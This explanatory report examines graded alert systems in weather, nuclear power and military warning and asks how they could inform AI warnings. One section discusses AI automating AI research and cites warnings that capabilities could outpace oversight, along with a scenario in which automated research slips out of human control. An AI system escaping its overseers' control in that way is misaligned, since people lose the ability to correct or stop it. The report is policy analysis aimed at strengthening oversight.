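# Graded alert systems in nuclear, pandemic and financial governance as models for AI warnings

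## What a graded alert system does

A graded alert system is a scale of danger with a few levels. An authority decides which level applies to the present situation, and other people use that level to decide how to act. Governments use these scales for nuclear power stations, epidemics, volcanoes, terrorism, failing banks and bad weather. Some carry legal force. When a US bank's capital falls far enough, for example, the law requires its supervisor to step in. Others only inform the public, for instance through a coloured map on the evening news.

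A graded alert system lets people agree in advance, while there is time to argue, on which evidence counts as alarming and who will do what in response. In an emergency, officials have little time and poor information, and those who would pay for precautions are usually lobbying against them. Agreeing beforehand leaves less to argue about at that point, though how much less depends on the system's design, which varies considerably. Researchers have proposed similar systems for AI, partly because AI systems have begun to do some of the work of building better AI systems.

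### The parts of a warning

The UK Met Office's weather warnings are a convenient example because most of the system's workings are easy to see. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, describes the service as it ran in the winters of 2012–13 and 2013–14. The service used a scale of four alert levels, each with its own meaning. Green meant no severe weather. The advice was to be aware at yellow, be prepared at amber and take action at red.

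Each alert level is based on an indicator, which is something that someone observes or measures. For heavy rain, the main indicator was a set of forecasts. Meteorologists ran a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counted how many runs produced a downpour. A threshold is the value or condition of an indicator at which the level should change. For the county of Devon, Economou and colleagues used thresholds of 18, 25 and 30 millimetres of rain in a day to separate very low, low, medium and high severity. The colour of a warning also depended on likelihood. The Met Office used a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and a colour in each cell. A high likelihood of low-impact weather gave yellow, and a low likelihood of high-impact weather gave amber. If a forecast met both conditions, the software that produced a first guess for the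 forecasters used amber, the higher colour.

A declaration is the official act by which a named person or body moves the system to a level. Until a forecaster issues the amber warning, nothing changes for anyone in Devon, whatever the model runs show. The delay between crossing the threshold and the declaration is short for weather but can be months for an epidemic or a bank, and much of the trouble with alert systems arises during that delay. Economou and colleagues point out that withholding a warning is also a decision, and that the consequences can be dire.

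Each level also has a response, the action to take when that level is declared. At amber, a householder in a street that floods might fit boards across the doors, and the council might put its drainage crews on call. Without set responses, the levels only describe the situation, and people who hear a declaration have to work out what to do when they have little time to plan.

The last part is the rule for lowering the alert level, which sets out what conditions must be met and who decides whether they have been. Weather services need to give this little thought, because rain passes in a day or two and the warning lapses with it. Slow dangers are harder because an indicator can hover around its threshold, repeatedly raising and lowering the level, and an official who lowers the level too soon takes the blame if the danger returns. One remedy is to set the threshold for lowering the level somewhat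 below the threshold for raising it, or to require a fixed quiet period first. A system with no rule for lowering the level tends to get stuck at a middle level that people learn to ignore.

### Early signs and late ones

A leading indicator changes before the underlying problem has grown, while a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. For a town at risk of flooding, a rainfall forecast and an upriver gauge are both leading indicators, though the forecast gives a day's warning and the gauge only hours. The number of flooded houses is a lagging indicator. It is a very reliable measure of flooding, but it comes too late to help a householder decide whether to fit flood boards.

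To use an early sign, somebody has to know how it relates to the harm. The Met Office's first-guess software treated the share of model runs showing heavy rain as if it were the probability of heavy rain. Economou and colleagues instead used one winter's forecasts and outcomes to work out how often each sort of forecast had come true, then used the corrected figures to predict the following winter. The corrected forecasts did better overall. The correction was possible because Devon has rain every winter, which provided a record of outcomes. Nobody can check a leading indicator this way for a danger that has never happened.

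### Who decides

Authorities differ in how far they let the indicator determine their response. Under a rule-based trigger, the authority must act when the indicator crosses the threshold. If Devon worked like this, an amber cell in the grid would require an amber warning, whatever the forecaster thought. Under guided discretion, officials start from a published indicator and may depart from it if they explain why. Under free judgment, officials decide without having to consider any particular evidence.

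The Met Office service left forecasters fairly free to depart from the colour generated by its software. They also consulted other models, drew on what they knew of each region's weak points, and chose the final colour subjectively. This freedom is useful because a forecaster may know, for example, that the ground is already sodden, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a forecaster changed the colour for a good reason or out of nervousness. Economou and colleagues call such systems heuristic, meaning that nobody has written down how the evidence and the possible losses lead to the warning. They add that the fear of losing public trust through false alarms may be exaggerated, citing earlier work that found false alarms do less damage to trust when people understand the basis for them.

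### Three jobs that look alike

People use the words "alert level" for scales that do quite different work, and the confusion has practical consequences.

Some scales rate an event after it has happened. The best known is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains. It has seven levels. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes levels 1 to 3 as "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 as "accidents". An INES rating does not drive the emergency response. The IAEA's *The INES Scale* says that INES "is not an emergency classification system" and that its ratings are retrospective. A decision to evacuate depends on the wind, the number of people nearby and how quickly they can leave, and the INES method does not account for all of these. Use of the scale is voluntary, and the NRC does not require American plants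 to use it when classifying events or notifying off-site authorities.

Readiness scales set how prepared an organisation is, including how many crews are on call and how quickly they could move. A council that puts its drainage crews on standby has raised its readiness without claiming that a flood has begun or asking householders to do anything. Most military alert conditions are of this kind.

A third kind of scale triggers duties. When the situation reaches a given level, a named party must take a specified action, such as notifying the county, submitting a plan or stopping dividend payments. The Met Office's amber warning creates no such duty for households, which are free to ignore it, but a council could require its own staff to act on the warning by writing it into its standing orders.

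Proposals for AI do not always keep these functions separate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, looks to nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure for models, and credits the IAEA with standard incident classifications that let different parties interpret an event quickly without renegotiating terms during a crisis. If that refers to INES, the IAEA's own guidance gives the scale a more modest role. An "INES for AI" would give the public and the press a common way to describe an accident, but no early warning of one.

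### When acting is worth the cost

Any warning that people can heed or ignore has four possible outcomes. Suppose that fitting flood boards costs the householder £200, that a flood in an unprotected house costs £10,000, and that the boards work.

| Outcome | Warning and boards? | Flood? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| False alarm | Yes | No | 2 |
| Miss | No | Yes | 100 |
| Correct rejection | No | No | 0 |

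A false alarm is a declaration after which the feared harm does not come. A miss is harm that arrives with no declaration, or with one too late to help. An amber warning that reaches a householder when water is already in the hall is a miss. Flood boards do not stop the rain, so the householder can look outside afterwards and see whether the alarm was false. But when the response can prevent the hazard itself, as when a quarantine ends an outbreak, a successful alarm and a false one may look the same to an observer.

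Meteorologists have long used these four outcomes to work out when a warning is worth heeding. Write C for the cost of acting, L for the loss that acting would avert and p for the probability of harm. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Not acting costs L with probability p, which averages out at p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

p > C / L.

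For the householder, C / L is 2 / 100, so the boards should go up whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2%. Leaving them in the shed costs 1 on average at a 1% chance of flooding and 5 at a 5% chance, while fitting them always costs 2. Across 100 days with a 5% chance, a householder who always fits the boards spends 200, and one who never does loses about 500. The householder who always fits them will do so unnecessarily about 95 times. When acting costs little compared with the potential loss, most alarms should therefore be false, and a high proportion of false alarms doesn't prove that the threshold was badly set.

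The same arithmetic explains why a graded alert system has several levels. Checking the forecast again before bed takes almost no effort, so it makes sense even at a tiny probability. Spending the night with relatives might cost 10, and if it too would avert a loss of 100, it makes sense only above 10%. Each level can trigger the actions worth taking at that probability, whereas a single alarm would have to trigger everything at once or very little.

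The rule assumes that C, L and p are all known. If the householder's possible loss lay anywhere between 100 and 10,000, the threshold would lie anywhere between 2% and 0.02%, and two careful people with the same forecast could reach opposite decisions. The rule also assumes that one party bears both the cost and the loss. Economou and colleagues drew up separate tables of losses for a householder and a forecaster, because a false alarm causes them different losses. They say that an agency that cannot quantify the losses has no right to issue warnings at all. That seems too strict, since it would stop officials from warning about the dangers they understand least, including some of the largest. But an official who declares an alert without stating any losses has still made an assumption about them, which nobody else can inspect.

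The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Tomorrow's forecast may be better than today's, and a delay may do little harm or be fatal.

Finally, the rule minimises the average loss, which is sensible for someone who faces the same modest risk many times. An authority may care more about avoiding a disaster than about its average expenses. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, worked through a case with thirty daily forecasts, a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, and protection that costs a tenth of the loss. The average total loss was lowest when the system gave warnings on about 8% of the days without the hazard, which by his formula means catching just under half of the days with it. The best setting for limiting unusually high total losses, defined as those exceeded only with some small chosen probability, gave warnings on 23%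 of the days without the hazard and caught about three-quarters of the days with it. Stephenson's model treats the days as independent and the underlying risk as constant. He notes that real hazards such as heatwaves come in runs, which generally makes the high totals worse. An authority concerned mainly with avoiding disaster therefore has reason to act at a probability below C / L and accept more false alarms.

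### Why AI has raised the question

AI research automation means using AI systems to build better AI systems, and developers say it is well under way. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy paper of September 2026, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. OpenAI reports that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. The worry is a feedback loop in which each generation of systems speeds up work on the next and years of progress fit into months. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, though limited outside checks have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that Anthropic shared with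 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Responding to the assessment, an Anthropic co-founder said that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) summarises a workshop at which experts disagreed about how far the automation can go.

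Officials may have to decide before any harm is visible. On 29 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that studies advanced AI models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to a passage Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, the institute also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do, and it acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data might slow development. Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024)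 had described a similar problem, in which a company automates its research in secret and loses control of the result. It recommended that the US government define "triggers" for its emergency plans in advance. Some developers had by then already published their own triggers, called capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they say they will add safeguards or restrict a model. Neither developers nor governments have a long record of past cases to help them set these thresholds. Mengesha observes that older safety regimes developed coordination over decades of practice, and doubts that AI governance can develop the same way, given the potentially graver harms and shorter time to respond.

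## Emergency action levels at nuclear power plants

Every American nuclear power plant keeps a list of conditions that count as an emergency. Each condition belongs to one of four emergency classes, and each class has a planned response from the plant and nearby authorities. Once a listed condition occurs, plant staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency of that class. This is close to a rule-based trigger, although staff may also declare an emergency for conditions not on the list.

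The system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of the plant's second reactor stuck open. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed, and cooling water drained out for more than two hours. Staff declared a site emergency shortly before seven, almost three hours after the accident began, and a general emergency at 7.24, when the reactor core was already severely damaged.

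The NRC issued its first guidance on emergency action levels (EALs) the same year. An EAL is a pre-set, observable condition that places a plant in one of the four classes. Since 1992 the NRC has also endorsed guidance that the industry writes, according to its *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). The current series, NEI 99-01, comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The sixth revision, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), sets out a generic scheme that each plant adapts to its own design and instruments.

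### The four classes

| Class | State of the plant | Dose beyond the site that triggers it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety may be slipping | None | Bring the operators to readiness |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or may have | 10 millirem | Have emergency staff to hand and keep authorities informed |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | 100 millirem | Staff the response centres and send out monitoring teams |
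| General Emergency | Severe core damage has begun or is imminent, and the containment may fail | 1,000 millirem | Start protecting the public |

The dose thresholds rise tenfold at each step because the designers started with the highest, 1,000 millirem, and set the lower ones as fractions of it. The Environmental Protection Agency advises authorities to consider sheltering or evacuating people at that projected dose, which is about as much as a CT scan of the abdomen. The Alert threshold is 1% of that dose and the Site Area Emergency threshold is 10%.

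An initiating condition describes in general terms what has gone wrong, such as a release that would give someone beyond the site more than 10 millirem. The EALs are specific criteria that an operator can check. For the 10-millirem release, one EAL is a reading on a particular radiation monitor that stays above a stated value for 15 minutes. Another is a dose calculation using the actual weather, and a third is a field survey with instruments. Meeting any one EAL satisfies the condition. Engineers calculate the monitor reading in advance from assumed weather, so operators rely on it only until a calculation with the actual weather is ready.

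Some EALs concern events instead of measurements. These events include earthquakes, toxic gas, a failure of the reactor's automatic shutdown, and attacks. In the examples in *Emergency Action Levels*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, a validated warning of a large hostile aircraft less than 30 minutes away means an Alert. An attack inside the plant's protected area means a Site Area Emergency, and the loss of physical control over safety equipment means a General Emergency.

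If several EALs apply at once, staff declare the highest class among them. Two Alert conditions still result in an Alert, even if they occur at different reactors in the same plant.

### Fifteen minutes, fifteen minutes and an hour

Operators must assess the indications, choose the emergency class and declare it within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available. The plant then has 15 minutes to notify the state and county, and must notify the NRC as soon as possible and within an hour. A county emergency manager should therefore hear of a problem within half an hour of its appearing on the control room's instruments. The NRC may hear later than the county because the county may have to evacuate people.

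Several rules keep the 15-minute limit for classifying an emergency from being extended. If an emergency action level (EAL) requires a condition to last 15 minutes, that period runs at the same time as the 15 minutes for classification, and staff should declare sooner if they can see that the condition will last. If they do not know when a release began, they assume that it has already lasted long enough. The one large exception is an EAL that depends on a laboratory sample or a calculation, for which the 15 minutes for classification start only when the result arrives. A sample of highly radioactive coolant can take several hours to collect and analyse.

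The Nuclear Energy Institute says the 15 minutes allowed for declaring an emergency are "not a 'grace period'" for repairs that would make a declaration unnecessary. But it also says staff need not declare an emergency for a condition that an operator promptly corrects first, because measures to protect the public should follow only from conditions that truly warrant them. Its example is a reactor that fails to shut down automatically while the backup water supply to the steam generators also fails to start. If an operator starts the water by hand in time, staff declare an emergency only for the failed shutdown. The rule is sensible, but it gives staff an incentive to try one more repair before declaring, and an inspector would have to judge afterwards whether the delay was innocent.

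### Who declares

At first, the shift manager in the control room classifies the emergency. As emergency staff arrive, responsibility passes to the plant's technical support centre and then to an emergency operations facility, which may be some distance away. The people in charge there have more advisers and fewer other tasks than the shift manager, who may have to classify the accident while responding to it. Under the guidance, plants should therefore provide wallboards or flow charts that a control room crew can use under stress with little help.

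The plant has the authority to declare an emergency because its operators see the instrument readings first, and 15 minutes is too short for a regulator in another city to gather the same evidence and deliberate. This gives the company a conflict of interest, since announcing its own emergency does some harm to its reputation. AI developers have a similar conflict over models they have not yet released.

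Nuclear regulation deals with the conflict mostly in advance. The NRC reviews each plant's scheme and must approve any change that would make the emergency plan less effective. The EALs have to use objective criteria and observable values, and two plants that follow the guidance should reach the same class in a similar event. Inspectors can later compare the instrument record with the time of the declaration. The NRC can also shut down a reactor if its emergency preparedness is inadequate and the owner does not fix it. A shift manager who waits is therefore breaking a rule, and outsiders can check this. A violation would be much harder to show if the rule were simply to declare an emergency when the situation seemed serious.

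### The three barriers

The most important part of the scheme tracks the three physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. The first is the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. The second is the reactor coolant system, the reactor vessel and the pipes that carry water through it. The third is the containment, the strong structure around both. Any one of these barriers keeps most of the radioactive material in as long as it is intact.

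Operators judge whether each barrier is intact, potentially lost or lost. "Lost" has a stricter meaning than in ordinary speech. The cladding counts as lost when radioactive iodine in the coolant passes 300 microcuries per gram, which corresponds to damage to roughly 2% to 5% of the cladding. The class then follows from the combination:

- Loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system is an Alert.
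- Loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency.
- Loss of two barriers, with loss or potential loss of the third, is a General Emergency.

Three barriers with three possible states give 27 combinations. Four of these are General Emergencies, 16 are Site Area Emergencies and four are Alerts. The table assigns no class to the remaining three. In one, all the barriers are intact, and in the other two, only the containment has a problem. A damaged containment releases very little if the fuel is undamaged, so the designers gave containment less weight. Other parts of the scheme may still classify these cases as Unusual Events. Three potential losses make only a Site Area Emergency, because no barrier has failed yet.

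Under the table, a plant with severe core damage can be in a General Emergency, the highest class, even while its containment is intact. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, nobody can reliably predict whether a containment will survive such damage, so the fact that it has held so far is not enough to justify a lower class. One threshold is the radiation level that engineers would expect inside the containment if a fifth of the cladding had failed and all the coolant had escaped. Below about that amount of damage, a release large enough to require protection of the public is unlikely. A reading above the threshold counts as a potential loss of the containment, even if the walls are undamaged and the pressure is normal. The other two barriers must already have been lost by then, so the reading puts the plant in a General Emergency, possibly before anything has leaked from the containment.

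### An imagined accident

Suppose a pipe inside the containment begins to leak at a pressurised water reactor, the most common American type. This plant's threshold for an Unusual Event is a leak of ten gallons a minute that lasts 15 minutes. The temperatures in the table come from sensors just above the core, and the thresholds of 700°F (371°C) and 1,200°F (649°C) are the guidance's generic values.

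| Time | What the operators see | State of the barriers | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A leak of 12 gallons a minute, still running at 02:15 | All intact | Unusual Event |
| 02:40 | They cannot isolate the leak and need a standby pump to replace the water | Coolant system potentially lost | Alert |
| 03:10 | The leak grows until the plant needs emergency core cooling | Coolant system lost | Alert |
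| 03:50 | The cooling pumps fail and the temperature passes 700°F | Coolant system lost, cladding potentially lost | Site Area Emergency |
| 04:15 | The temperature passes 1,200°F and staff begin the procedure for restoring cooling | Coolant system and cladding lost | Site Area Emergency |
| 04:30 | The procedure has not worked after 15 minutes | Coolant system and cladding lost, containment potentially lost | General Emergency |

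The accident gets worse at 03:10 and again at 04:15, but its emergency class does not change. Staff still have reason to watch these changes, because after 04:15 the plant is one threshold away from a General Emergency. Because the two 15-minute periods run concurrently, the shift manager or a successor should declare the General Emergency by 04:30. The plant should notify the state and county by 04:45 and the NRC by 05:30. If it becomes clear at 04:20 that the pumps will not restart, the shift manager or successor should declare the emergency then.

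So far no measurable radiation has left the containment. Most of the readings are lagging indicators of the leak, but they are leading indicators of harm to the public because engineers know the order in which the barriers tend to fail and what each failure allows. Accidents can depart from this order. For example, a broken steam generator tube can let coolant bypass the containment, and a release may then reach the 1,000-millirem threshold before the barrier table indicates a General Emergency. Staff therefore check both doses and barriers, and declare the higher emergency class.

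### Emergencies that are not on the list

No list of conditions can be complete, so the scheme includes EALs that depend on judgment. The emergency director, whoever has the authority to declare an emergency at the time, may choose a class whenever the situation reasonably fits its general definition. The director may also judge a barrier lost or potentially lost on any evidence. When a threshold is about to be crossed, the director should declare the class at once. This matters most for the highest classes because evacuation takes time.

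This discretion lets a worried director declare an emergency class without a matching EAL, but it gives no general permission to disregard a valid reading that the director thinks overstates the danger. Delay is possible because the director must first confirm that a reading is valid, by checking related instruments or sending someone to look. The Nuclear Energy Institute wants this check to leave "no doubt" about the instrument or the condition while still allowing a timely declaration, two demands that can conflict when instruments disagree. The institute also warns that overstating a threat carries its own risks, since people can be harmed in an evacuation.

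Staff also do not declare an emergency when planned maintenance produces a reading that would normally meet an EAL, provided the work goes as intended and stays within the limits of the operating licence.

### What happens outside the fence

At an Unusual Event, state and local officials receive information and may have to help if the plant asks. At an Alert, emergency personnel stand by in case the situation worsens. At a Site Area Emergency, officials staff their response centres, the people who would run an evacuation near the plant take up their posts, and the government updates the public.

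In a General Emergency, the company running the plant must also recommend protective action, such as asking people in part of the surrounding emergency planning zone to stay indoors or leave. It cannot order them to do so. Local government, which has the authority and prepared plans to act, receives the recommendation and issues the advice. The company must show in advance that these officials can decide promptly whether to alert the public, and a new reactor cannot get an operating licence without reasonable assurance that protective measures would work.

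The NRC grades its own response on a separate scale from the plant's. It may monitor from a regional centre, activate a team at its headquarters, or move to an expanded activation in which its chairman takes charge. At a General Emergency, the Department of Homeland Security becomes the lead federal agency and the NRC continues to provide technical support.

De-escalation is less gradual than escalation. After a General Emergency, or a Site Area Emergency with lasting damage, the 2012 guidance recommends ending the emergency and entering a recovery phase without stepping down through the lower classes. An Alert may end as soon as its cause is gone and the plant's other requirements are met.

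### What experience changed

No American plant has declared a General Emergency, the highest of the four classes, since the classes came into use, so most experience with it comes from exercises. Counts of declarations also leave out some crossed thresholds. If staff discover that a condition met an EAL but has since passed, they do not declare an emergency after the fact, but they report it to the NRC within an hour of the discovery. A search for missed alarms would therefore have to include these reports as well as the declarations.

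False alarms raise the opposite problem. A plant may retract an emergency notification if, for instance, staff learn that a faulty instrument produced the reading. A retraction corrects the record but cannot undo actions people have already taken. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024) reports that the institute rewrote its advice on retraction based on experience at plants.

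The same document describes a flawed EAL that the institute deleted. The EAL based an Alert on samples of contaminated liquid, which staff could not collect in the field and take to a laboratory within the 15-minute assessment period. The institute attributes the flaw to "insufficient vetting" when it drafted the previous revision. It also expanded its advice on choosing instruments, drawing partly on emergency-preparedness findings, and added a section about past problems with the equipment that plants use to project doses. A regulator can find weaknesses like these without waiting for an emergency.

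Most of the other changes made the scheme less sensitive to minor events. Revision 7 removed the Unusual Events for an hour-long release at twice the permitted limit and for some losses of water or power at a reactor that is already cold. It downgraded radiation that blocks access to equipment for normal operation from an Alert to an Unusual Event, because plants have people and procedures for dealing with it and do not need to call out the whole emergency organisation. It also stopped using a plant's estimated ability to cope without electric power when deciding whether a blackout is a General Emergency.

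These deletions are fairly well justified where a higher threshold remains. A radioactive release still triggers an Alert at 10 millirem, a hundredth of the dose at which authorities would consider evacuating people. But the lowest class is partly meant to give early notice of events that might get worse, and the companies that wrote the revision also bear the cost of declaring emergencies. Local officials will now learn of some small events only through routine reports, or not at all.

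The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed Revision 7 in September 2025. The notice of that decision, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2025), records a 30-day public comment period and states that plants generally do not have to comply with the guide. A company can keep its existing scheme or propose another that meets the regulations. Southern Nuclear, which runs several plants, had already discussed with the NRC a move from Revision 6, according to the NRC's *Summary of June 5, 2025, Observation Pre-Submittal Meeting* (2025). Details were still open a year later, when Young (2026), in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, asked on the institute's behalf how the new condition for a reactor that will not shut down applies to boiling water reactors, the other main American type.

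### Fukushima and the loss of instruments

EALs depend on instruments, which a severe accident can disable. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake shut down the running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami followed. A draft of the seventh revision of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* puts the wave at more than 14 metres and describes how the loss of power led to core damage in three reactors. At Units 1 and 2 the batteries also failed, leaving the operators without most of their readings. Workers connected car batteries to restore some gauges.

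A little over an hour after the tsunami, the plant's owner told the government it could not confirm that water was reaching those two reactors. More than two hours later, at 7.03 that evening, the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency. In the American system, the plant's own declaration starts the response, so local officials would not have had to wait for a national leader.

American staff could also have declared an emergency on several grounds without a working gauge. Under Revision 6, losing all alternating-current power for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot is enough for a Site Area Emergency. The designers chose this level because studies of accident risk had found long blackouts to be a major cause of core damage. At a boiling water reactor, if operators cannot determine the water level, that counts as a loss of the coolant system and a potential loss of the cladding,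 which is also a Site Area Emergency. If the operators also believe that the core is being damaged for lack of cooling, their procedures call for flooding the containment. That counts as a loss of the cladding and a potential loss of the containment, which puts the plant in a General Emergency.

A gauge that gives a false reading is more dangerous than one that gives none. On the first evening, the restored gauge at Unit 1 showed water above the fuel, although the fuel was already exposed and melting. To reduce this risk, the American guidance is for plants to avoid thresholds such as "off-scale low", which an operator may be unable to distinguish from a broken instrument, and to look for other signs that agree. Studies after Three Mile Island found that the neutron detectors at pressurised water reactors behave erratically when the core is uncovered, so the scheme uses erratic readings as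 one sign of water loss.

Even so, Revision 6 did not require the instruments behind the EALs to have emergency power. The NRC did impose stricter rules for the water-level gauges in used-fuel pools. In March 2012 it ordered every American plant to install a main and a backup gauge in each pool, with independent power supplies and a display that people could reach after a severe accident. The order did not cover the gauges inside the reactors, even though the pools at Fukushima had kept enough water to protect their fuel.

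## Military readiness levels and the US colour-coded terror alert

A military alert can affect the danger itself, because that danger comes from other people, who may notice the alert and react to it. Declaring an emergency at a nuclear plant changes what people do but has no effect on the reactor. The United States grades the readiness of its forces on the DEFCON (defense readiness condition) scale. Separately, US officers use a series of conference calls to decide whether a missile attack has begun. From 2002 to 2011, the country also had a colour-coded terrorism alert for both the public and officials.

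### Five levels of readiness

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, created the DEFCON readiness levels in 1959. In a memo quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), they argued that a uniform system would help them direct their commands clearly and judge quickly how ready each one was. Lower numbers mean higher readiness, from 5 in peacetime to 1.

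| Level | Typical situation | Posture of the forces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Peacetime | Normal readiness |
| 4 | Regional tension that needs closer watching | More intelligence work and tighter security |
| 3 | Greater tension that might involve US forces | Readiness above normal |
| 2 | Serious threat to US forces or allies | Higher readiness, short of the maximum |
| 1 | War imminent or under way | Maximum readiness |

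Each command has its own detailed instructions, most of them secret. Smithsonian Magazine describes one DEFCON 3 order that put bomber and missile bases on short notice, closed the blast doors of an underground command post in Colorado, and restricted the movements of the president and vice president.

The president and the secretary of defense control the DEFCON level, and commanders have some authority over their own forces. Different commands can be at different levels. No published threshold obliges anyone to act, so the decision is left to their judgment. The government does not normally announce the level. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, the levels are primarily for use between the Joint Chiefs and the commanders.

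### October 1962 and October 1973

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. American forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 and kept dozens of armed B-52s in the air around the clock. Its commander, General Thomas Power, radioed his crews about the alert in uncoded English, apparently without asking Washington, and Soviet listeners could hear him. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. The blockade, the fear of an invasion and a private American promise about missiles in Turkey also influenced that decision, so nobody can say how much the alert contributed.

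In October 1973 the United States raised its military alert level as a deliberate signal to the Soviet Union. Egypt and Israel were at war, and on the evening of the 24th the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce a ceasefire together, adding that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met other senior officials at the White House without President Nixon, and shortly before midnight US forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3. Smithsonian Magazine lists this among the alerts that the White House ordered in the hope of avoiding war.

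The next day the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations force without troops from either superpower. But Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the Kremlin's meetings, later wrote that some of the leadership wanted to mobilise troops in reply and that Brezhnev chose not to respond. The alert may have worked as a signal, but it also nearly provoked a counter-alert. In the United States, reporters asked Kissinger whether the administration had staged the alert to distract from the Watergate scandal, which he denied.

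A signal can also be too unclear to interpret. American forces went on a secret nuclear alert in 1969, and some historians believe Nixon meant it to frighten the Soviet Union into helping to end the Vietnam War. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that the editors of the State Department's documentary history found no definitive explanation in the classified record. A rival watching from outside has little chance of working out what an alert means if historians with access to the files cannot.

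### Three conferences

Judging whether missiles are already on their way is a narrower task than deciding how ready to be, and officers may have only minutes to do it. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could have taken much less. Around 1980, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, assessed the evidence together with Strategic Air Command and two command centres, one at the Pentagon and a reserve in Maryland.

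Officers at the four command posts first held a missile display conference among themselves. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started some precautions to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives counts for each stage.

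| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

About one in 37 of the possible threats reached the second stage, and none reached the third. The first stage produced so many alarms because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, and other sources of heat can resemble a missile's engine. Each false alarm took only a few minutes of a few officers' time.

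The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). But a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the incident below that level, so the senators' figure of four is probably right.

The main protection against error was a second kind of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then track the missile. Because the two rely on different physics, they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

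A second radar can help identify a false missile warning. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the warning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) explained that the duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line at once, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

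### November 1979: a training scenario

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Carter that accompanies Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit an attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

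By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. However, PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts than either source, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

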